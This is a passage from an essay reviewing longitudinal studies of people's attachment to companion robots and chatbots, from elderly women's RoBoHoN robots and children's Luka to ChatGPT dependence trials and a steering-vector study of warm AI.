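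This guilt may be the sense of duty towards a companion that De Freitas describes, but hosts may also feel guilty towards the researchers who lent them the robot. The Roomba owners' guilt makes guilt towards the researchers more plausible, since few people think a vacuum cleaner is lonely, although none of the owners reported feeling obliged to use it for the study. It would help to know whether hosts still feel guilty once they own the robot and nobody is going to ask about it.

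### Five women in Osaka

The longest of these studies come from Osaka University and used RoBoHoN, a humanoid robot made by Sharp that is about 20 centimetres tall. It sits in its charging station, talks like a little boy, and replies according to fixed rules. In the first trials it said good morning at seven and good night at ten, and in between it sometimes sang or did exercises unprompted.

In *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline*, Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) first placed a robot with an 88-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She liked to hug the robot, and after it fell and broke its neck, the team fixed it to a bedside table. They had solved their technical problems after three months but left the robot with her for six because she wanted to keep it.

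They then put robots in the homes of five women aged 84 to 89 who had milder cognitive problems and lived alone. The trial lasted between seven and 20 weeks, depending on when each woman joined. The robot recorded anything that sounded like speech, and nearly two-thirds of a sample of 114 recordings turned out to be the television. To measure how much the women talked to the robot, the team therefore counted only recordings made when its camera detected a nearby face turned towards it.

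On this measure, voice activity fell after the first week and later levelled off, as one would expect if the novelty wore off and a routine remained. The evidence is thin because it covers only four of the women, and when the researchers checked their method, they found that about 39 per cent of the recordings it counted were not speech to the robot. Some of the steady level may have been other sound, such as a television playing near RoBoHoN.

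The final interviews contain stronger signs of attachment. One woman said that since her husband died 30 years earlier, nobody had answered when she came home, but now the robot did. When she was out, she felt she had to hurry back and apologise for being late. The fifth woman, whom the researchers left out of their graph, had spent 58 days in hospital after a mild stroke. She worried about the robot the whole time and asked her doctor to let her go home sooner.

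Her distress is more convincing evidence of attachment than an older person's remark, after a week with a LOVOT, that they would miss it. She also seems to have both missed the robot and worried about its welfare, and a patient who wants to leave hospital early for a robot's sake could come to harm. These women are not typical, though, because the researchers recruited people who were keen to have a robot.

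*A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly followed the same five women, because the dates, diagnoses and cognitive test scores all match and the ages fit. The team took the robots away in March 2021, brought them back in May and left them for 18 months. The women, by then aged 85 to 90, answered a loneliness questionnaire just before the robots returned and four times afterwards. Scores run from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean more loneliness.

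| Woman | Before | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months | Wanted to keep the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87, late-onset psychosis | 51 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 48 | Yes |
| 85, Parkinson's disease | 39 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes |
| 90, mild cognitive impairment | 45 | 29 | 30 | 22 | 33 | Yes |
| 85, late-onset psychosis | 47 | 42 | 46 | 43 | 45 | Yes |
| 86, mild cognitive impairment | 34 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 26 | No |

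The average loneliness score for all five participants was 43 before the robots returned, 36 at four months and 37 at the end. Nagata and colleagues write that the early fall in loneliness did not last, which they say is consistent with a novelty effect. The fall did not last for the two women with psychosis, but the 90-year-old and the 86-year-old stayed well below their starting scores throughout.

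This doesn't show that the robot made them less lonely. The women's starting scores were taken after two months without a robot they had grown fond of, and missing it may have raised those scores. The pandemic also affected how many people they saw, and the 86-year-old began attending day care more often and had more family visits. Depression scores got worse for two of the five women. One had advancing kidney disease, and the other was having trouble with people at her day centre.

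Wanting to keep the robot had little to do with becoming less lonely. The 87-year-old was nearly as lonely at the end as at the start, but she used the robot every day and valued its steady presence. The 86-year-old's loneliness score fell by eight points, yet she was the only participant who did not want to continue using the robot. She found it repetitive, though she agreed it was company compared with being alone.

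She seems to be the same woman who said, after her first six weeks with RoBoHoN, that she felt they understood each other and that she was moved when it sang for her. The woman who worried about the robot in hospital is also in the later study. When it remarked on the heat, she put something cool beside it, and at the end she wanted to keep it. These two cases are weak evidence that delight in a robot's conversation may fade faster than the habit of looking after it.

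The most common complaint was about the robot's conversation. Four months in, six of the women and caregivers interviewed criticised how it talked, and its replies were often slow, repetitive or off the subject. They liked being greeted and being told the date and the weather. The robot scored well on a usability questionnaire throughout, but Nagata and colleagues point out that the score mainly reflects how easy it was to operate. The researchers also lost the interaction logs in January 2022, when a standard model replaced the customised robot, so there is no log of how much the women talked to the robot over the last ten months. The only evidence for that period is what they and their families reported.

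### What better conversation might change

Nagata and colleagues also cite research on Hyodol, a talking doll tested with isolated older people on low incomes in South Korea. Users' depressive symptoms had fallen significantly after three months, but the improvement was no longer evident at six months. A benefit can fade while people still want the companion, as the 87-year-old in Osaka did.

Karotz and RoBoHoN did not run on large language models. Results covering six months or more are hard to find for talking robots that do, such as recent versions of ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people. Better conversation might have kept the 86-year-old interested, since her main complaint was that the robot had so few topics. Nagata and colleagues expect that smoother turn-taking, staying on the subject and less repetition would help more than adding many new skills.

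It is less clear how much difference a language model would make to the other four women, who wanted to keep a robot that already bored or confused them at times. The 90-year-old said hearing the date and weather each morning gave her day a rhythm. One of the women with psychosis was confused when the team gave her an identical-looking replacement, because its count of the days since it was first switched on had restarted. A robot that says something different every morning could be more interesting to people with memory problems, but also harder for them to live with.

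## A children's reading robot four years later

None of the home studies above lasted longer than 18 months. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, went back to families who had taken part four years earlier in a study of Luka, a reading robot for preschool children. Luka is a 24-centimetre owl with a camera, a speaker and a screen that shows its eyes. When a child opens a picture book in front of it, Luka recognises the page and reads it aloud.

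In 2021, 20 families around Toronto with a child aged three to six used the reading robot Luka for about six months. The researchers interviewed 19 of them again in spring 2025, when the children were seven to ten and too old for its lessons, and 18 still had the robot. The other family had moved abroad and couldn't be reached. Even if it had thrown its Luka away, 90% of the families would have kept theirs, so dropouts can't explain this result as they may explain the later enthusiasm for Karotz.

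Even families who kept Luka recalled that their use dropped a lot after the first year and had settled at a low level by the third and fourth. Zhao and McEwen give counts for some of what families did with the robot, but use only words such as "many" for the rest.

| What families did or said in 2025 | Families out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Still had the robot | 18 |
| Made it part of a household routine | 14 |
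| Described affection or concern for it | 12 |
| Valued it as a memento or symbol | 11 |
| Still used it now and then for stories or entertainment | 10 |
| Kept it charged | "Many" |
| Played music on it | "Several" |
| Used it with a younger brother or sister | "Some" |
| Had given it away | 1 |

The same family can appear in several rows. Zhao and McEwen also count decisions about where to display the robot as routines, along with bedtime stories and play with younger siblings, so a Luka that stayed on a bookshelf all year could count toward the figure of 14.

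### Why families kept it

Families may have kept Luka because they were still attached to it, because it reminded them of the past, or because they didn't like throwing away something that worked.

A few children show signs of attachment in the strict sense. Eight-year-old Ella, who is afraid of the dark, takes Luka to her room for a story or soft music. Her mother said it makes Ella feel that someone is there, as a safe haven does. When the battery ran flat in another home, a boy called Ethan cried that his family had killed the robot. He calmed down when it restarted. Nine-year-old Lucas said Luka was kind of like his little brother and that he would be sad to lose it, though he knew it was a robot.

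Zhao and McEwen write that children in ten families seemed attached to Luka as "a transitional object or attachment figure", which are different things. The psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott coined the term "transitional object" for something like a blanket that comforts a small child during separations from a parent, and children usually outgrow it. Only "a few" families used Luka for comfort at difficult times. In one of them, a mother typed messages into an app for Luka to speak to her child, so the comfort may have come as much from her as from the robot.

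Parents valued Luka largely as a reminder of the past. They compared it to a baby book or a favourite blanket, and one described it as "freeze-framing a part of her childhood". This parent is attached to her daughter, and the robot reminds her of what her daughter used to be like. Children can be nostalgic too. Mira keeps Luka on a shelf with her storybooks and special toys. She doesn't play with them all the time, but she likes knowing they are there.

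People's ties to a robot as a keepsake may outlast other ties to it because a keepsake needs no charging, updates or conversation. Such ties also complicate the idea, drawn from Lakhan's work, of testing for attachment by asking whether a substitute would help. A new Luka wouldn't help a nostalgic parent, because it never read to her daughter. Yet she doesn't turn to the old one for comfort or draw confidence from it. People can therefore find a companion irreplaceable, and be upset to lose it, while being attached to it only in the way someone is attached to a coffee mug.

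Some families may have kept the robot because they disliked waste. One parent said that throwing it out would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift", and that this had nothing to do with believing it was alive. Luka is small, its basic functions work without the internet, and no family reported that theirs had broken down, so keeping it took up little more than some shelf space. They had probably paid for it, too. The study describes families who had recently bought one, although Zhao (2025), in *One child called the robot "my little brother"*, writes that the researchers placed the robots in homes. It is hard to tell whether 18 out of 19 is unusual without knowing how many of their other toys and gadgets from 2021 these families still had.

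Zhao and McEwen did not sort families by their main reason for keeping Luka, but if 18 families kept it and 12 described affection or concern for it, at least six kept it without describing either. To tell the families' reasons apart, it would help to know what each would do if the robot broke or a neighbour with a four-year-old asked for it. A family that only disliked waste would be glad to give it to the neighbour. A nostalgic parent might keep it even if it no longer worked, while an attached child would want it fixed, like the AIBO owners who paid for repairs.

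The one family that gave Luka away had moved to a smaller home in 2023 and passed it on to a younger cousin. The mother thought her daughter had always seen it as more of a tool than a friend. Zhao and McEwen take this as a sign that weaker attachment makes a robot easier to part with. That is plausible, but the lack of space could also explain why the family gave it away. Their account of this family is also inconsistent. Elsewhere they say that the same child made a name plaque for the robot, and they quote the mother on how it symbolises her daughter's growth. Either they attributed the plaque and the quotation to the wrong family, or this family was fonder of Luka than their explanation suggests.

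### Parents' memories and children's views

The families were unusually willing, having bought a reading robot, joined a six-month study of it and agreed to talk about it again four years later. Families who lost interest in Luka within a month probably didn't volunteer.

Parents also did much of the talking. The accounts of Ella and Ethan both come from their mothers, and the original study, *Let's read a book together* (2022), also focused on parents' perspectives. All but one of the children took part in the 2025 interviews, where they drew how they had used the robot at five and how they used it now. Drawing is a good way to get a child's own view, but a parent and an interviewer asking about Luka were always present. Some children may have exaggerated their fondness to please the adults, while others may have hidden it because a nine-year-old might not want to admit to liking something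 for babies.

The interviewers asked directly about feelings for the robot, what it represented and whether the family had found new uses for it. The three main themes in the results, emotional attachment, symbolic value and practical repurposing, match those questions. The answers show that all three occur, but asking about them directly makes them seem more common than they would in an ordinary conversation.

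Fifteen families described moving from novelty through normal use to nostalgia. Zhao and McEwen warn that these accounts rely on memory and suggest that records of when families switched the robot on would have strengthened the findings. In the article for a general audience, Zhao makes a stronger claim, that Luka's emotional role "had deepened". To show that, the researchers would have needed to measure attachment in 2021 and again in 2025.

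### Children followed over weeks and months

Other researchers have followed children's relationships with a robot over much shorter periods. Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) studied 342 Dutch children aged eight and nine who received a Cozmo, a small toy robot with an expressive face. The children rated statements such as "Cozmo can be happy and angry" on a scale from one to five. Their average score for anthropomorphism was 2.88 after a short video of the robot and 3.42 after half an hour of play. It was still 3.43 two weeks later, then fell to 3.22 by the end of the eight-week study. Almost everyone answered the last questionnaire, so dropouts had little influence on these averages.

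The averages combine two groups. The larger, with 266 children, started at 3.10, rose to 3.63 and was still at about 3.5 at the end. The other 76 children started at 2.14, rose to 2.71 and fell back to where they had begun. Nearly four-fifths of the children therefore hardly declined, although Zhao and McEwen describe this study as showing a general decline with some exceptions. Age, sex and trouble with other children did not predict which group a child belonged to, but children who had seen more real robots in the media were more likely to be in the larger group.

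The children's use of Cozmo fell much faster than their belief in its mental life. In the same project, *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024) found that acceptance dropped most sharply after two to four weeks. Only about 30 per cent of the children used the robot consistently for eight weeks, according to the University of Amsterdam's *social robots and children* (2022), an account of Chiara de Jong's doctoral research. Many children must therefore have kept thinking that Cozmo could be happy or angry while leaving it switched off, which suggests that anthropomorphism is a poor guide to attachment.

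De Jong found that competition from other toys and a lack of motivation explained the drop better than fading novelty or disappointment. But competition and fading novelty are hard to separate, because children will choose other toys more often once a toy is no longer new. The children were allowed to keep their Cozmos, so visiting their homes now would be a better test of why families keep robots than 19 interviews about Luka.

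Companionship can also grow while belief in a robot's humanity fades. Michaelis and Mutlu (2018), in *Social Reading*, gave 12 children a reading robot for two weeks and found that their sense of companionship lasted. Kühne and colleagues report that the number who saw the robot as a companion rose from seven to ten, while the number who described it in human terms fell from 11 to six. Lucas's remark about his robot little brother fits this pattern. With only 12 children, a few changed answers make a big difference to these counts.

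How long children stay engaged with a robot at school seems to depend a lot on how varied its behaviour is. In *A Two-Month Field Trial in an Elementary School* (2007), Kanda, Sato and colleagues put a humanoid robot called Robovie in a classroom. They had programmed it to call children by name, adapt its behaviour to each child and share "personal" matters with those who had spent a long time with it. Many children were still interacting with it after two months. Zhao and McEwen report that spontaneous play became less frequent, but that by the eighth week the children treated Robovie as a normal member of the class.

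Zhao and McEwen's summary of another well-known study is misleading. They write that toddlers' interest in QRIO, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot, decreased over a few months until some children ignored it. *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007), the original paper, reports nearly the opposite. The researchers brought QRIO into a Californian nursery class for 45 sessions of about 50 minutes over five months. Five students who did not know the purpose of the study watched videos of 15 of the sessions and rated how well the children and the robot were interacting.

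Interaction improved steadily over the first 27 sessions. The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions, and in six of these it danced to the same song 20 times in a row. Interaction quickly got worse, but it returned to its earlier level when they restored the robot's full range of behaviour for the last three sessions. The recovery fits habituation better than a pure novelty effect.

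The children also became gentler and more sociable with QRIO. Early on, some cried when it fell over, but after a month they seldom cried and instead helped it up. By the end they touched it much as they touched each other. When its battery ran low and it lay down, they covered it with a blanket and said "night-night". They never hugged the teddy bear the researchers had left in the room for comparison.

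This is good evidence that interest in a robot need not fade within months, although the evidence for the recovery comes from just three sessions. A human operator also sent the robot an instruction about every two minutes. The operator was Tanaka, who worked for Sony, the company that built QRIO. Toddlers change a lot in five months, so some of the early improvement may have come from their becoming more sociable with everyone. But growing up can't explain the sudden decline when the robot became repetitive.

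### Outgrowing a robot

The toddlers came back to QRIO when it became interesting again. An eight-year-old who can read well may have no reason to come back to Luka, even if it gets new picture books, because she no longer needs someone to read to her. Luka still does what it did in 2021, unlike Karotz, which failed when it couldn't read out the weather forecast.

Boredom, failure and outgrowing the robot all show up in a usage log as declining use. Asking the child doesn't always reveal which one it was. The girl whose family gave Luka away said she "outgrew" it, but by then she was also more interested in her tablet and other toys, much like the children who dropped Cozmo within a month. Knowing what replaced the robot would help. She has probably outgrown it if she now reads to herself at bedtime, but she may just have found something more entertaining if she watches videos instead.

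Some children changed the relationship instead of ending it. Eight-year-old Emma said that she was now the teacher and Luka was sometimes her student. Others made up bedtime stories for the robot. A bond can apparently outlast its original purpose if the child takes on a new role, in these cases teaching the robot or looking after it.

Outgrowing a companion may even be the aim. *Beyond Usability* (2026), a study of autistic children who had a social robot at home, found that continued use reduced anxiety but did not consistently help them interact with people. After the researchers withdrew the robot, several children initiated more social contact and became better at recognising emotions. The sample was modest and the intervention lasted only eight weeks, so these findings are a better reason to study planned withdrawal than to take robots away from children.

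Taking a robot away from a child is also different from letting her lose interest in it at her own pace. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports that children often bonded with a robot within a week. One father wanted to know what breaking that bond might do before his family took a robot for a year. *I don't Want You to Die* (2025) describes children facing the same problem when a robot's manufacturer closes. The families with Luka robots had years to decide what to do with them, and the girl who gave hers away had agreed to it beforehand.

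## New chatbot users in their first weeks and months

The families with Luka had the same robot in 2025 as in 2021, but chatbots changed a lot over those years, and so did the results of studies that asked people to talk to one regularly. People who chatted with a scripted bot liked it less after three weeks, whereas some people who confided in a bot built on a large language model said after five weeks that they felt attached to it. But the later studies also recruited different people and gave them different instructions, so better technology may explain only part of the change.

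### Getting to know a chatbot

Croes and Antheunis (2021) tested whether people could become friends with Mitsuku, a scripted chatbot that had won the Loebner Prize for humanlike chatbots four times. Over three weeks, 118 people each had seven five-minute conversations with it. As the weeks went by, they found it less appealing as company and told it less about themselves, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) summarise these results in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*.

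In van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019), Croes and Antheunis say that the participants, mostly students, at first found Mitsuku funny and were impressed by how much it knew. But they soon noticed that it repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats, and sometimes gave replies that made no sense. The seven five-minute conversations totaled only 35 minutes, so this looks more like disappointment than the slow boredom that set in with Karotz.

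Croes and Antheunis point out that people's conversations become more personal as they get to know each other, but that this did not happen with Mitsuku. The idea comes from the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's 1973 social penetration theory, which holds that people grow closer by telling each other about themselves. *Better Data from AI Users*, a field experiment with a robot that talked about itself to children at home, stresses that one person's disclosure encourages the other's. Two colleagues might begin with football and the commute, move on to complaints about their manager, and a year later talk about one of their divorces. They cover more topics (breadth) and say more personal things about them (depth), and they continue as long as the rewards seem to outweigh drawbacks such as embarrassment.

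The theory gives a reason why Mitsuku failed. If a chatbot forgets what someone told it in an earlier conversation, the next one has to start again with superficial topics. Mitsuku also disclosed little about itself when people confided in it, and it often reminded them that it was a robot.

Replika did better, at least with people who had chosen to use it. In *A Longitudinal Study of Self-Disclosure in Human-Chatbot Relationships*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzæg (2023) sent questionnaires every two weeks for 12 weeks to 28 people who had recently started using the app. They had already published interviews with 25 new users, also followed for 12 weeks. Most bonds formed gradually, much as the theory predicts, but people differed in how soon they began to confide in Replika and in what happened next. It helped that Replika offered them varied activities and met a need for contact or self-reflection.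 Technical problems and unpredictable behaviour held some relationships back and could end them.

The questionnaires fit the theory less closely. The range of topics could shrink as a relationship matured, and people could experience talk about their day, or even a fantasy game, as intimate. A chat log that narrows to everyday topics, such as lunch, could therefore reflect either a fading bond or a settled one.

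Recruitment may explain part of the difference between the Replika and Mitsuku findings, so it should not be attributed entirely to Replika's technology. Skjuve and colleagues counted people as new users if they had been on Replika for eight weeks or less when the study began, so anyone who had tried it for an evening and deleted it was unlikely to take part. Croes and Antheunis gave Mitsuku to everyone who signed up for their study. If they had interviewed only those who kept chatting with it by choice, they might also have found some bonds that formed gradually.

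### Attachment scores after a month

For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether they felt attached. In July and August 2024, they had 89 people talk to ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google Gemini or Pi about things like stress, health worries and close relationships for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks. A comparison group of 60 people used the internet and AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the two groups for gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions, and deliberately recruited many lonely people.

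Every week, participants rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that they felt attached to their chatbot. The ratings rose by 61 per cent on average in the group that confided in a chatbot and by 28 per cent in the comparison group, a difference of 33 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 64). At the end, 36 of the 89 agreed that they felt attached, and 45 felt more attached than at the start. One participant wrote, "I cried saying goodbye to them on Monday night," and felt that ChatGPT knew things about them that even close friends did not.

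Percentages make the rise look bigger than it was. A one-point rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 2 (disagree) is a 100 per cent increase, even though the person still doesn't feel attached, while the same rise from 4 to 5 is only 25 per cent. The average rating was 2.58, on the "disagree" side of the midpoint. The confidence interval is also so wide that the true difference between the groups could be trivial.

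The instructions could also have produced some of the rise. Chandra and colleagues suggested five activities, one of which was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. People who are paid to do that for five weeks, and who have to report every week how attached they feel, may well say they feel more attached. The two groups' ratings also aren't fully comparable, because the first group rated the chatbot they had used every day and the comparison group rated AI in general, which is harder to feel attached to.

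It is also unclear what participants meant by "attached". Of the 45 whose ratings rose, 21 disagreed when the exit survey asked whether they had developed an emotional attachment. The group that confided in a chatbot became more comfortable using AI to talk about stress, health and personal struggles, but no more comfortable seeking companionship from it. They were also more likely than the comparison group to call AI a primary source of emotional support, though their average rating was still below the midpoint. These results suggest that the chatbot became a modest safe haven, somewhere people could take their troubles, but that they did not want it as a friend.

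Chandra and colleagues modelled the weekly ratings and found no significant sign that the gap between the groups widened over time. The gap may have opened in the first week or two and then held steady. Ratings that were still climbing in the fifth week would give more reason to expect greater attachment later.

*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly people can start to report attachment to a chatbot. The researchers recruited people who already used Replika or Character.AI and asked them to rate their own companion on seven-point scales. The participants then chatted once a week for four weeks with "Study Bot", a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It had no name or character, and its main instructions were to listen and keep its replies short. From the second week, it could draw on a person's earlier chats. After each weekly chat, participants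 rated Study Bot on the same scales. The figures below show how much higher they had rated their own companion than Study Bot, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Rating | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79* | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96* | 1.01* | 0.80* | 0.54* |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92* | 1.17* | 0.95* | 0.81* |
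| Withdrawal | 0.65* | 0.65* | 0.73* | 0.64* |

After a single chat, people's attachment to Study Bot was not significantly lower than their attachment to their own companion, which most had used for over a month. Nobody becomes attached in the strict sense after one conversation, so the ratings must reflect something people brought to the chat. Hwang and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of Study Bot, and they suggest that people carry their way of relating to one chatbot over to a new one. It is also possible that some people give high ratings to everything.

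The gap widened in the second week and then narrowed again. Hwang and colleagues conclude that in a month, with as few as four conversations, people can develop the kind of relationship with a new chatbot that they have with their own. The table does not support so strong a conclusion, because the gaps in intensity and withdrawal were nearly as large in the fourth week as in the first. The intensity scale includes the statement "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me", and the withdrawal scale covers whether people would become restless or troubled if they couldn't use the companion. People seem to have warmed to Study Bot without minding much whether they lost it, which would mean it was not yet an attachment figure.

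Dropouts may also explain part of the later recovery. Of the 110 people who had the first chat, 84 had the fourth, and those who found Study Bot dull were presumably the most likely to leave. The researchers fitted curves to the ratings and estimated that most of the gaps that were closing would disappear after another two to four chats. But the type of curve they used keeps rising ever more steeply once it turns upwards, so it can't show people's feelings levelling off, as they usually would with familiarity.

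The depth of people's disclosures is the best evidence for social penetration theory in these data. People told Study Bot less personal things than they told their own companion, but the gap shrank by nearly half between the first and fourth weeks. Hwang and colleagues list this measure as one that "diverged over time", but their figures show the gap narrowing.

### When nobody is paying people to chat

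In all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to keep talking to the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano, of Princeton University, checked what happened after the paid period ended. They randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika for ten minutes a day for 21 days or to play *New York Times* word games, such as Wordle, for the same amount of time. Participants earned more if they missed fewer days, and had to send screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished did their task 6.6 days a week on average.

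Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 14 of those who had used Replika had chatted with it since the study, and six were still using it. Of those who had played word games, 40 had continued after the study and 26 were still playing. So three weeks of almost daily conversation did not create a lasting habit for most people who had not sought out a companion.

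Guingrich and Graziano report this under the heading of attachment, but it measures habit. Wordle has a new puzzle every day and takes a few minutes, so people can play it for years without turning to it for comfort. The study had no attachment questionnaire, and it can't show whether the people who stopped using Replika missed it. Still, people usually try to stay close to what they're attached to, and most of these participants stopped using Replika even though the basic version was free.

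The follow-up suggests that improvements in chatbots alone don't explain stronger bonds. New Replika users in the Norwegian studies gradually formed bonds with it, while most of those in the Princeton study stopped using the same app. The Norwegian participants had downloaded Replika for their own reasons, whereas the Princeton participants had been randomly assigned to use it. Someone who wants a companion may tolerate its faults long enough to grow fond of it.

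In the Princeton study, people who said on the first day that they wanted company or support were more likely to see Replika as humanlike over the next three weeks. Loneliness did not predict this. Those who saw it as more humanlike also reported that it helped their relationships with friends and family more, but they scored no better on a separate questionnaire about their social lives. They may have rated Replika's effects generously because they liked it.

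One effect disappeared within the three weeks. After seven days, the Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). The difference was almost the same after 14 days but was no longer significant by day 21. A two-week study would have shown that talking to a companion chatbot makes people want to connect with others, but would not have shown that the effect was temporary.

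### Do heavy users become dependent?

People can become more attached without becoming more dependent. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, dependence rose by about 9 per cent in the group that confided in a chatbot and by about 10 per cent in the comparison group. At the end, about 15 per cent of each group had at least one symptom of dependence (13 of 89 people and 9 of 60). The group that confided in a chatbot reported more withdrawal than at the start, but withdrawal rose by nearly as much in the comparison group.

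However, Chandra and colleagues asked only 89 people to confide in a chatbot every day, so they could easily have missed dependence in a few heavy users. The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, ran a much larger experiment, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a more distant, professional one. They also assigned people to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, making nine conditions.

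The outcomes were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis, reports that people who used a voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for how long they talked. If an engaging voice keeps people talking for longer, and talking for longer harms them, this adjustment hides the harm, so the revised result is safer to rely on.

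The link with heavy use is much easier to see. Most participants used ChatGPT for little more than 140 minutes in total, or five minutes a day for 28 days, but a small number used it far more. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by total time, those who used it most had become more dependent, reported more problematic use and saw less of other people.

This does not show that using ChatGPT more makes people dependent. The researchers randomised the kind of chatbot and the topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Dependence could therefore have come first, since a person who has begun to rely on a chatbot will open it more often. Something else could also have caused both. A divorce, for example, might lead a man to talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night, see less of the friends he shared with his wife and come to rely on the chatbot. The measures also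 partly overlap, because compulsive use is one form of heavy use.

The trial's conditions offer a weak test of whether heavier use causes dependence. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. If that combination led people to talk more, and talking more made them dependent, people assigned to it should have ended up more dependent than the rest. The trial found no such difference. But each condition had only about 109 people, most of whom used the chatbot for roughly the minimum time, so the trial could have missed an effect on a few of them. To settle the question, researchers would have to randomise how much people use a chatbot, for instance by capping some participants at ten minutes a day.

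Even if the link is causal, it appears weak. Guingrich and Graziano describe the associations as statistically significant but small. They also note that Fang and colleagues' study had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month less lonely and less sociable, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have missed any jump in the opening days, when the chatbot's voice was new to nearly 70 per cent of participants. Only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited completed the study. The trial would understate dependence if the people who dropped out were becoming uncomfortably reliant on ChatGPT, and overstate it if they found it boring.

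### Three months of emotional conversations

OpenAI also ran an observational study of some of its heaviest users. For three months from late 2024, Phang and colleagues tracked about 6,000 people who had, on at least one day, been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk with it aloud. They excluded people who mostly spoke languages other than English. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations. A language model checked the transcripts for 25 signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone by a pet name.

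Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the signs. The top tenth showed them regularly, and for a few people a particular sign appeared in more than half of all conversations. To measure change over time, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of each person's conversations that contained a given sign. Most of the lines were flat or sloped down, but a minority sloped up.

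This is the largest piece of evidence on what happens after the first month, and it goes against the idea that heavy users are generally drawn in deeper over time. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because people entered the study on a day when they had used voice mode exceptionally heavily. Some were probably going through something unusual, and their conversations would have become less emotional afterwards whatever they felt about ChatGPT. The analysis of change also covered only people with at least 14 days of use, about half of the group, so it left out anyone who tried voice mode intensively for a week and gave up.

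The share of emotional conversations can also fall while their number rises, as when someone goes from two emotional chats out of four in a day to three out of 12. The researchers analysed only voice conversations, so a person who switched to confiding by text would appear to have stopped confiding.

The people whose lines sloped up are the ones to worry about, but some lines would slope up by chance because one person's daily figures vary a lot. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the chatbot's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the rest. OpenAI has the data to find out whether these users were still becoming more involved a year later, but outside researchers do not.

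### From three months to a year

The studies make it likely that some people come to feel attached to a modern chatbot within weeks, especially if they use it for emotional support. In the study by Chandra and colleagues, about two in five did, by the loosest possible measure and under instructions that encouraged it. The studies also suggest that dependence, where it occurs in the first three months, affects a small minority of heavy users and hardly shows up in averages. Most people who try a companion because someone asked them to will stop using it.

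These findings give little indication of how people who become attached will feel after a year. Skjuve and colleagues and OpenAI each followed people for about three months, but neither used an attachment questionnaire. The studies with attachment scores stopped after four or five weeks, when the scores had risen a little and may already have levelled off. The first month looks much the same whether attachment later fades as the chatbot's manner becomes predictable, stays where it is, or slowly deepens, as it does between partners.

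The robot studies show that an early trend may not continue. A study of Karotz that stopped while opinions were still falling would have missed the recovery, and a four-week study of Luka would have ended long before families' use dropped.

Study Bot never had more than three earlier conversations to draw on, whereas a companion that someone has used every day for a year may have hundreds. Over a year, the user will also probably have at least one really bad week, which a single month may not include. Attachment is most likely to show during such a week.

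Chandra and colleagues paid for two months of ChatGPT, so some participants could probably have kept using it for a few weeks after the study ended. But they gave the last survey at the end of the fifth week. In a longer study, they could have asked the participant who cried on saying goodbye to ChatGPT whether, by September, that person still missed it, had gone back to it, or had found that another chatbot would do just as well.

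## A four-week trial of AI that seeks a relationship

A chatbot that jokes, takes an interest in someone's day and talks about its own feelings may be easier to grow attached to than one that only answers questions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by giving 2,028 UK adults versions of the same AI that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The trial was no longer than most of the chatbot studies above, but it measured how much people enjoyed the AI separately from how they felt about losing it, so it offers the most direct evidence so far on whether liking and wanting diverge.

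### A dial for warmth

The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, call an AI "relationship-seeking" if it expresses personality and feeling and acts as though it wants a bond with the user. They controlled this behaviour in Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and alter.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation to produce a reply. The researchers added another list of numbers, called a steering vector, at one of the middle layers. They first had language models write thousands of test cases, each with a warm reply and a cold one. If a user complained about work, for instance, the warm reply might say that the AI had been worrying about them, and the cold one might list ways to handle a difficult manager. A training procedure then adjusted the vector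 until adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made cold ones more likely.

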